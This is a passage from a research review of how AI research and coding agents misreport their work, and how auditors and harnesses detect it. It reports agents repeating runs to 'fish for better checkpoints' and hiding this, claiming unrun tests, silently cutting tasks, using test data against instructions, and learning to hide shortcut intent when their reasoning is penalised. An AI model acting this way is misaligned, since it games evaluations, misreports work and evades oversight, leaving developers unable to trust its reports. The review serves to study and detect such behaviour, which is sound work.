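If there is no effect, and each e-value is valid given the earlier results, the chance that *E* ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Two tests with e-values of 4 and 6 multiply to 24, which passes that threshold. This limits the risk that an agent reports a false effect because it kept testing until something looked significant.

POPPER analyses existing databases and doesn't run physical experiments, so it can mistake a statistical association for a biological mechanism, as it did with a gene in a type of white blood cell. More analysis of the mouse data would not have helped Kosmos either, because it needed measurements over time that no one had yet taken.

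### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to keep results and explanations separate in the report. An agent can report that A had the stronger predicted binding for this target and say that it did not test why. It can also state the range of conditions it tested. But the early-photon agents limited their claims and were still wrong about the mechanism, so agents also need to check the explanation itself.

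A scaffold that makes the agent question its conclusions helped only partly. In Eulig's study, none of the five Claude agents with the scaffold defended a wrong mechanism, compared with three of the five with the open-ended prompt. However, four of the scaffolded agents stopped using arrival times as their main evidence when they reached the step for considering what could be wrong. Three counted photons instead, and one used a statistical classifier. These four avoided a wrong explanation by giving no mechanism for their final choice.

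All five had computed an early fraction, but four tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, although the signal is strongest between 0.5 and 2 nanoseconds. The scaffold also fixed the distances, so its steps may not account for all of its benefit. Both Gemini runs that used the scaffold still defended a wrong mechanism, so developers should retest a scaffold after changing models.

Broader evidence indicates that ordinary scaffolds make little difference. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the traces the agent ignored evidence it had gathered, and in 53% it made claims it never tested. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in task success, and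 the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

That comparison suggests that developers shouldn't expect much from rearranging prompts and tool calls alone. But it covered only two scaffolds, both general-purpose ways of calling tools, and it measured task success rather than the quality of explanations, so it doesn't show that a scaffold built around refuting claims would fail.

Prompts can also target overclaiming directly. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a reflection prompt to check whether an agent has dismissed a whole class of methods because of one run. Such a prompt is easy to add, but agents often fail to act on problems they have already noticed. The agents Fei and colleagues studied regularly wrote down serious flaws and then left their conclusions unchanged. Fei and colleagues suggest that the harness could reject a report until the agent changes either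 the result or the claim, though they did not test this.

Clearer instructions give the agent less room to choose a convenient analysis. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly which effect to estimate, the gap between its conclusions about alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 percentage points to 72. When Yang also identified which variables came after the exposure, it fell to 54. That is still a large gap between two analyses of identical data, and whoever writes such instructions must already know the right method.

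The most promising remedy is to require the agent to name a test that could refute its claim, but the agent may choose a test that the claim is certain to pass. In one run described by Fei and colleagues, an agent claimed that a combination of three technologies was only an emerging research field. It said it would abandon this claim if, among other things, more than half of the papers in its collection already covered all three. By its own count, the share was about 0.67%, and it could never have come close to half because each technology was a narrow search term. Someone other than the agent should therefore set the test, or at least approve it before the agent sees the result.

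## What a true report can leave out

An agent can write a report in which every claim passes the four tests and still mislead the reader. Suppose the scores in the binding example vary from run to run, and the agent runs the program ten times on variant A. The ten scores average −7.2, the same as B's, but the best three average −8.4. The agent writes, "In runs 2, 5 and 9, A averaged −8.4, compared with −7.2 for B." Those runs took place, the agent read their outputs correctly, the average is right, and the sentence offers no interpretation. The harness would have a valid receipt for each run. But the reader will probably conclude that A binds more strongly than B, which the ten scores don't support.

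This is an omission because the report leaves out something in the trace that the reader needs. An agent can also omit a failed attempt or a risk it noticed.

### Why most of the trace doesn't belong in a report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much agents left out in their collection of 5,851 coding sessions. They matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the trace and calculated

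omission rate = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions)

The rate averaged 0.906 over the 5,115 sessions where they could measure it, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. They also measured recoverability, or how much of the trace a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading or editing a file. Compared with the real lists, the model's lists had an average F1 score of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and both missing and extra actions lower the score.

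These numbers mostly reflect how short the reports are compared with the sessions. Each claim can match only one action, so "I ran the tests ten times" counts as reporting one run and omitting nine. The median report makes four claims, which can cover at most 7% of the median session's 59 actions. If all four were correct, the report would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, and the actual median was 0.14.

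A developer rarely wants to read about all 59 actions, since many are searches and file reads. The omission rate counts an unmentioned file read the same as an unmentioned test failure. It was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it is a poor indicator of whether the work went well.

### Unreported changes of plan

A changed plan is easier to miss than a skipped file read. Agents in these sessions abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had announced. The index that compares a report with the plan and the trace rose as agents departed from their plans. But it was positive, meaning the report was closer to the plan than to the trace, in only 38.7% of sessions, so most reports showed no drift. A different similarity measure put the share at 73.1%, but it penalises comparisons with a long trace, so the lower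 figure is more credible.

Departing from a plan is often sensible, because agents learn things as they work. It also had no measurable relationship with whether developers later changed the code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). But a developer who has read the plan can be misled by a report that resembles it. If the agent claims to have done a step it abandoned, the claim is a never-run action. If it doesn't mention the step, the report may contain no false claim, but the developer will still assume that the agent did it.

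### What a reader can learn from the reports

A more useful measure is whether a reader can answer questions about the work. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a study called CtxGap. Coding agents worked on 37 real issues from Python software projects in four stages: investigate, write a fix, test it and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a language model extracted facts from the full record of the run and wrote questions about them. The researchers kept 4,799 of these questions. The same model then answered them in fresh sessions, using only the material it was given. The table shows the results.

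| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly. They still had the information and had not put it in their reports.

The gap remained when the work succeeded. In 30 of the 37 tasks, the final code passed hidden tests. At the end of those tasks, readers scored 57.1% with the reports and 91.9% with the full record.

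One missing fact was clearly important. An agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, realised that its change could cause a server error for sites with certain custom user accounts. The error could occur when someone changed their password and then visited from another device. The reports didn't convey this, even though the last instruction had been to assess the remaining risk. A reader with the reports missed the problem in all three attempts, while a reader with the full record found it every time.

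Other missing facts mattered less. In a task on the testing tool pytest, an agent tried to run the tests on the original code for comparison. Its command temporarily undid the agent's changes, then crashed before any tests ran. The agent restored its changes, repeated the comparison successfully and reported only the final results. Most developers would be happy with that summary, but CtxGap counts the crash as missing information.

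The 40.7-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much useful information the reports lacked. Xu and colleagues had two language models judge whether each of 200 questions from the set would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 scored questions that both models considered relevant, readers answered 55.3% correctly using the reports and 91.4% using the full record. No human checked these relevance labels. In a separate simulation, a model acting as supervisor changed its instructions 18.9 percentage points more often after learning a missing fact than after seeing a fact it already had, but there was little evidence that the new instructions used the missing fact.

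The main result also depended on one model, HY4-preview, which extracted the facts, wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. When a DeepSeek model wrote, answered and graded a separate set of questions on the same runs, the gap was similar, at 39.8 points. The 37 tasks weren't a random sample and included too many easy ones, but the gap was slightly larger, at 43.8 points, with 39 more tasks included.

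#### Mentioned, but too vaguely to use

The reports mentioned many of the missing facts, but without enough detail. Two people each examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover. After weighting, one person attributed 55% of the gap to vague mentions and 42% to facts that the report didn't mention. The other attributed 59% and 34%. The confidence intervals for vague mentions include 50%, so vague mentions may or may not account for most of the gap.

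In one case, an agent reported that it had tested its fix with a fake version of a database program. It didn't name the two scripts it had written or explain what each did, so the reader couldn't answer a question about them. Few supervisors would need those details. But a phrase like "some compatibility risk remains" would be just as hard to act on, and it could be the only warning the developer gets.

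Mentioning a vaguely reported fact again didn't help readers. Across 99 such facts, the extra mention changed their scores by −0.2 points, while adding evidence from the trace raised scores 18.9 points above the version with the extra mention. The researchers knew the answers when they chose that evidence, and some of it repeated an answer almost word for word. Without the cases of near-repetition, the gain was 13.8 points.

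The reports were least likely to convey failures. An automatic classifier classed 89% of the gap on failures as information the reports had not conveyed, compared with 55% of the gap on progress. These percentages include vague mentions as well as complete omissions.

### Reporting the best of many runs

Selective reporting is an omission that makes the results look better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clear case from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The evaluators compared the models' results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

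Both agents struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the agents then submitted the best result for each dataset. The transcripts show that the agents knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them.

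Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but this fell to 15% after the evaluators excluded the selection effect and allowed for its slower training. The agents also left out how much they had borrowed from existing methods. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and that it is unclear whether the agents were cheating or confused.

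Selecting the best run can produce an apparent improvement from nothing. If the scores of *n* equivalent runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best one exceeds the true average by about

gain = σ × *k*ₙ

where *k*ₙ is 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by coding agents on a standard benchmark and found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. At 1.5 points, the best of ten attempts at the benchmark would look about 2.3 points better than average. Papers often present improvements of 2 to 3 points as progress.

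A selected result can overstate an improvement that is real. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) describes agents that tuned neural networks to solve physics equations. One chosen design had an error of 0.00066 during the search, lower than in any of ten later retrainings. The search result therefore overstated the design's usual accuracy, but the retrained networks still had, on average, less than a hundredth of the original design's error. Readers know both facts only because the paper reported the retrainings.

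### A fifth type or a separate dimension?

Omission arguably deserves to be a fifth type because it can do as much harm as the other four. A developer who never hears about the Django error isn't helped by every sentence in the report being true. A benchmark based on only four types might also pass a report like the one about runs 2, 5 and 9, since none of its claims departs from what the tools returned. Selective reporting also needs its own remedy, because an agent could copy every number correctly and still choose only the flattering ones.

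But the four tests classify claims, and an omission isn't a claim. An omission rate would also have no natural denominator, since almost every report leaves out almost everything in the trace. Whether a missing fact matters also depends on the reader. A developer may not care about the crashed pytest command, but someone debugging the agent's harness might want every detail. Omissions also come in degrees, as the vague mentions show.

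Some omissions become departures when the agent draws a conclusion. If the sentence about the three runs continued "so A binds more strongly than B", it would fail the fourth test, because the ten scores don't support that generalisation. The conclusion would be a confabulated interpretation caused by selective reporting. InnovationEval's misleading claims of improvement fit this description. Without such a conclusion, the sentence fits none of the four types, but it is just as misleading to anyone who draws the obvious inference.

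Treating completeness as a separate dimension handles both situations better. An auditor would classify a report's false claims by type and separately record what the reader needed but didn't get. This keeps the four types usable, but a report can pass all four tests and still be incomplete, so passing them isn't enough to approve it.

### Starting from the trace

Every check described so far begins with a claim and looks for support in the trace. To find an omission, the checker has to begin with the trace and ask what the report lacks. CtxGap's method can be adapted for this:

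1. List the events in the trace that the reader would need to know about, such as unresolved failures, repeated experiments, abandoned steps and risks the agent noticed.
2. Write a question about each one, with an answer taken from the trace.
3. Give the questions and the report, without the trace, to a person or model that hasn't seen the work.
4. Add the missing information wherever the reader can't answer.

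The first step needs the most judgement, so someone should settle what kinds of event belong on the list before the agent starts. Otherwise the agent could decide that its discarded runs were unimportant. The third step catches vague mentions, which a keyword search would accept.

Software can find some omissions without asking any questions. To detect selective reporting, the harness could group the completed runs by experiment and compare the number in each group with the number reported. In the binding example, it would find ten runs of A and only three in the report. The reruns in InnovationEval were only nearly identical, so the harness should also group runs whose settings differ slightly. The report could then give the average and spread of each group.

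An auditor can detect selective reporting only if the trace contains the discarded runs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) required automated research systems to keep a version-controlled log of every trial, with its code and all its scores. To test for selection bias, the study examines which of five candidate results a system chooses in each project. If the system keeps choosing results with high test scores even when the other evidence contradicts them, it is reporting selectively. An auditor can find this pattern across many projects even when each individual choice looks defensible.

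For abandoned steps, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the plan beside the trace and marking the steps with no matching action. They also suggest marking outcomes the agent never verified.

A report can be improved without making it longer. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports from the full record at about the same total length, readers' scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Telling the model to focus on the kinds of fact that reports usually lacked gave no detectable further improvement. In another experiment, they kept the original reports and added a summary. An ordinary summary raised the score only from 51.2% to 51.8%, while one with a fixed structure raised it to 59.7% but was twice as long.

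A supervisor could also ask the agent what failed and which experiments it repeated. This is promising because the agents scored 93.6% on direct questions, but those questions were about specific events the researchers already knew had happened. Nobody has tested whether agents answer broad questions as fully, especially when the honest answer would make their results look worse.

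## Whether the types share a cause and need separate remedies

Reporting tests that were never run and misquoting an average are different mistakes, but training may have given agents a habit that causes both: writing a complete, confident report regardless of the evidence. If so, developers should change that habit, and sorting departures into four types would do little to help them.

### The case for a single cause

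The best-known argument of this kind is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that some errors are unavoidable after pretraining, especially about facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, and that models state those errors confidently because of how they are graded.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for a guess is then

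*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

Their argument is about questions and answers, but it extends to agents. A grader who reads only the report will usually prefer a report without gaps, and each type of departure can fill a gap. In the binding example, the invented third run completes the experiment, a hasty reading of the scores settles which variant is better, a half-remembered mean fills the table, and the hydrogen bond supplies an explanation.

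Agents seem to put finishing first. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by hand. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but wrote down the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it cut down the task without permission.

A single cause would also explain why a new model can improve on several types at once. Compared with Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote far fewer papers with contradicted numbers, false claims of completed work or misleading conclusions. Anthropic presumably didn't fix each of these problems separately.

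### Do the types rise and fall together?

The same pattern holds across all nine agents in the benchmark. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers the judge placed in five of its categories.

| Agent | Contradicted numbers | False claims of completed work | Misleading comparisons or conclusions | Test data used in development | Misreported baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
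| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The first two columns have means of 9.44 and 7.56. Multiplying each agent's two deviations from those means and adding up the products gives 164.8. The squared deviations add up to 226.2 for contradicted numbers and 136.2 for false claims of completed work. The correlation is therefore

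*r* = 164.8 / √(226.2 × 136.2) ≈ 0.94

Contradicted numbers correlate almost as strongly with misleading comparisons or conclusions (0.93), the category closest to confabulated interpretation.

These correlations are very high, but they are weak evidence for a shared cause. Most of the 0.94 comes from the difference between two groups of agents, three with few failures and six that failed the integrity check on every paper. Among the six weaker agents, the correlation is only 0.28, although their counts of contradicted numbers vary so little (from 11 to 14) that a real relationship would be hard to see. Nine agents is also a small sample, and six of the nine come from two developers.

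The categories also overlap, so one mistake can count twice. Of the 114 papers that failed, at least 39 must be in both of the first two columns, since those columns contain 85 and 68 papers, a total of 153.

All the counts also come from one judge, GPT-6-Astra. When it graded the same 52 papers four times, it reached the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them. But a fairly consistent judge could still be harsher on one agent's papers, which would raise all of that agent's counts together.

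The fourth column suggests another explanation, that the agents may differ in general ability or care, so the better ones make fewer mistakes of every kind. Using test data in development is a fault in the experiment and can occur even if the report is honest, yet it correlates with contradicted numbers (0.69). A habit of confident writing wouldn't obviously lead an agent to misuse test data.

The last column doesn't fit the pattern as well. Together, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had 39 papers with contradicted numbers, and the three open-weight agents had 38. But the open-weight agents misreported baseline results in 12 papers and the Claude agents in three. So two groups of agents can be about equally unreliable with numbers overall and still differ in which numbers they get wrong.

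### What a shared cause would leave unsolved

Even if training causes all four types, most people who build agents use a model that someone else trained. They have to work with the tools, the harness and the prompt, and the types differ there.

Some remedies suit one type. Telling agents to copy values from the simulator's report corrected their numbers, while telling them to round properly did not. Code that inserts stored results into the text prevents copying errors but can't show whether a hydrogen bond exists. A scaffold that made Claude agents question their conclusions stopped them from defending wrong mechanisms, but mostly because they abandoned the measurement that needed explaining.

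Better grading would also help with some types more than others. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose deters a guess only when the model knows it is unsure. An agent that invents a run it has no record of should have low confidence in the result. An agent that has read the binding scores backwards may be 95% sure that B is better. At a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, the penalty won't deter this agent, because it still expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points from saying so.

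Pressure to finish doesn't always lead to a false report either. In one run that Lee and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6-Sol developed a method for modelling forces between atoms. The method beat the baseline when the agent held back a fifth of the data for testing, but did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset. It also missed its target for learning from less data and did worse on all three additional materials. The agent stopped trying to improve the method, wrote the paper around these outcomes and reported the limitations.

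The strongest evidence for treating the types separately is probably Fei and colleagues' comparison, in which the frequency of invented results differed twelvefold between two models while that of unsupported claims hardly varied. But nobody has applied one remedy to a set of agents and counted all four types before and after, so the case for separate remedies depends on comparing studies that used different agents and tasks.

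### Repairs written for each kind of error

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, come closest to testing type-specific repair. They worked with TRAIL, a collection of 148 agent runs in which annotators had labelled every error, and wrote a repair template for each of its 19 kinds of error. Three templates correspond roughly to types of departure:

- For an invented tool outcome, the template removes the claim or replaces it with a request to call the tool.
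- For a misread output, it makes the agent parse the output and check that the required fields are there before using them. If the check fails, the agent must retry or ask for clarification instead of guessing.
- For an unsupported statement that has nothing to do with a tool, it removes or hedges the statement.

TRAIL has no category for altered numbers, so there is no template for them.

Hou and colleagues used the templates to find out whether one error leads to another. They took runs in which an error of kind A came before one of kind B, and had a language model rewrite the step containing A. The agent then continued from the repaired step. One LLM judge checked that A was gone, and another checked whether B still occurred. The effect of A on B is

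Δ = average of (*B* before repair − *B* after repair)

where *B* is 1 if the later error is present and 0 if it is absent. The later error disappeared in 57.5% of 294 trials, and 12 of the 13 suspected links passed the study's threshold of 0.15.

These figures probably overstate the effects. The test included only runs in which B had occurred, and agents vary from one attempt to the next, so B would sometimes have disappeared without any repair. The calculation doesn't compare repaired runs with reruns of the original step. The trials also covered only six of the 19 kinds of error. On a second collection, where a language model had to simulate the rest of each conversation, the judge couldn't assess the effect in about 70% of trials.

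The study doesn't show that specific repairs beat generic ones, because Hou and colleagues never compared their templates with a general instruction such as "check your work". They leave testing a complete repair loop to future work. A fair test would randomly assign runs with known departures to a specific repair, a generic instruction or a plain rerun, then count the departures of each type.

The results offer a third explanation for why types occur together, besides a shared cause and a difference in general ability. One departure may produce the next, as when an invented run leads to a wrong average. Knowing these links also helped two open-weight judges find errors. The researchers built a map of the links from some of the runs and tested it on 25 others, where it raised one judge's score from 24.7 to 33.1 out of 100 and the other's from 31.1 to 33.5.

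### Slip, guess or deception

The four tests show where a claim departs from the trace, and their results don't depend on the agent's intent. When an agent reports "All tests pass" and the trace shows only that no tests ran, the claim could be a slip if the agent lost track of what it had run after the harness compacted its history. It could also be a guess if the agent assumed that such a small edit couldn't have broken anything, or a deception if the agent knew it hadn't run the tests and expected the claim to earn a reward.

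Intent is therefore best treated separately from type. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* similarly classifies misleading outputs by whether they are a by-product of training or something the model selected to achieve an end, and separately by what they misrepresent. It also distinguishes false statements from omissions and from pragmatic distortion, in which the wording misleads even if it is literally true. All 35 benchmarks it reviews test for false statements, and none targets pragmatic distortion.

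An agent's written reasoning occasionally reveals its intent, as when Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as fishing for better results. Usually the evidence has to come from many runs. Yang sets out what each conclusion about an agent's reasoning would require:

- To show that the wording of a task affects an agent's conclusions, a researcher must change the wording and keep the data the same.
- To show that the agent's beliefs are involved, the researcher must also measure those beliefs separately. Yang did this by having each agent compare pairs of propositions 162 times per subject.
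- To show motivated reasoning, the researcher must examine the steps of the analysis, because an agent that weighs the evidence honestly and one that searches for a preferred answer can reach the same conclusion.

In 1,800 runs, the agents' conclusions tended to follow their prior beliefs whether the data was medical, electoral or geopolitical. Signs of selective analysis were weaker in the election and geopolitical tasks than in the medical one. So even with controlled data and a record of every step, it was often hard to tell why an agent had reached its conclusion.

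A similar experiment could test for deception about actions. A developer could give an agent the same coding task many times, telling it in some runs that the grader will see the trace and in others that the grader won't. If false claims of passing tests were rarer when the agent was told the grader would see the trace, slips alone wouldn't explain the difference. The comparison should include only runs in which the agent skipped the tests, since an agent told about the check may be more likely to run them.

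Some remedies work whether or not the agent meant to mislead. If the harness prints the list of completed tool calls, a reader can see that no tests ran. Intent matters more for training, because a model that makes honest mistakes needs better information, while one that has learned to deceive needs different rewards.

### Training models to admit faults

OpenAI has tried to change those rewards by training models to confess. After its normal answer, the model writes a separate confession reporting whether it followed its instructions and what it did wrong. The grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there affects the reward for its answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

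Asking an agent about its work should help most when the model has the facts but left them out of its report. An agent that skipped the tests or reported only its best three runs can check its context and say so. The agents in Xu and colleagues' study usually answered correctly when asked directly about their work.

Confessions are less likely to catch a mistake that the model doesn't know it made. An agent that believes a higher binding score is better has nothing to confess, and one that has dropped a digit will notice only if it looks at the output again. Confessions might catch some confabulated interpretations but not others. The agents that noticed serious flaws and left them in their reports could have admitted them, but those that misunderstood the early photons in the particle-detector study thought their explanation was right. These are predictions, because OpenAI didn't sort its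 tests into these four types. A confession also leaves the false claim in the report, where someone may read it without reading the confession.

How a developer uses an admission matters as much as getting one. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had found a similar effect in a deliberate experiment, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on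 its tasks, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. They advise against putting strong pressure on a model's written reasoning.

Both cases involved reasoning rather than reports, but the same thing could plausibly happen to confessions. If a developer lowered the reward for an answer whenever the model confessed to a shortcut, training would discourage confessions. Researchers would also lose some of their best evidence of intent, since a model is most likely to reveal in its written reasoning that it knew a claim was false.

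### An auditor that reads the whole record

A general-purpose auditor could replace separate checks if it caught every type. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a research system that saves its reasoning, code and results after every step. A separate audit agent can search this record and answer questions about it.

The researchers took 50 claims the system had made while building a program to classify stars whose brightness varies. They altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, had to identify the altered claims and cite evidence against them. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 altered claims and raised one false alarm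 would score 0.96.

The lower score of 0.268 means that the auditor missed at least two-thirds of the altered claims, not that it did worse than guessing. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. Without the record, the auditor had little basis for objecting to a plausible number.

How the record was organised also mattered. The same auditor did worse with records from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent, even though these usually contained the evidence. In the Kosmos record, only three of six auditors noticed that someone had raised a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the summary pointed to another file for the true value. In the coding agent's record, the evidence was scattered across separate experiments, and all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model.

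#### Which types the audit covers

Most of the examples Queen and colleagues describe are altered numbers, and the missing warning is an omission. An auditor with the full record should also be able to find never-run actions by searching for the work a claim describes, but none of those examples tests this.

The test can't measure how well the auditor catches the other two types when they occur naturally. The researchers treated the 25 unaltered claims as correct, so if the original agent had misread an output or confabulated an explanation in one of them, an auditor's objection would have counted as a false alarm. The researchers say the scores measure how well errors in records are detected, not scientific correctness.

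In a second test, eight people each had an hour to find planted errors in an agent-written paper. All eight had the paper and its code, and four also had the full record and an audit agent. Those four found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the other four. The groups were very small, and the design doesn't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the record. Only 14 of the 33 problems that the group with the audit agent reported matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real.

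Audit agents have also found real faults. One traced some suspicious predictions to an earlier round in which the system had downloaded test data despite instructions not to. The researchers reran the work from the last checkpoint before that round, with tighter restrictions.

Unsupported explanations needed a different kind of audit. The agents in both tests could only read the record, but another version can run new analyses in a separate folder. A biologist working with DiscoveryAgent used this version to recheck a claim that a group of immune-system genes was unusually rich in possible drug targets. Well-studied genes have more entries in drug databases, and the original analysis hadn't accounted for this. After the new analysis accounted for it, only the association with small-molecule drugs remained. Reading the record could not have settled the question, because the original agent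 had never run that comparison.
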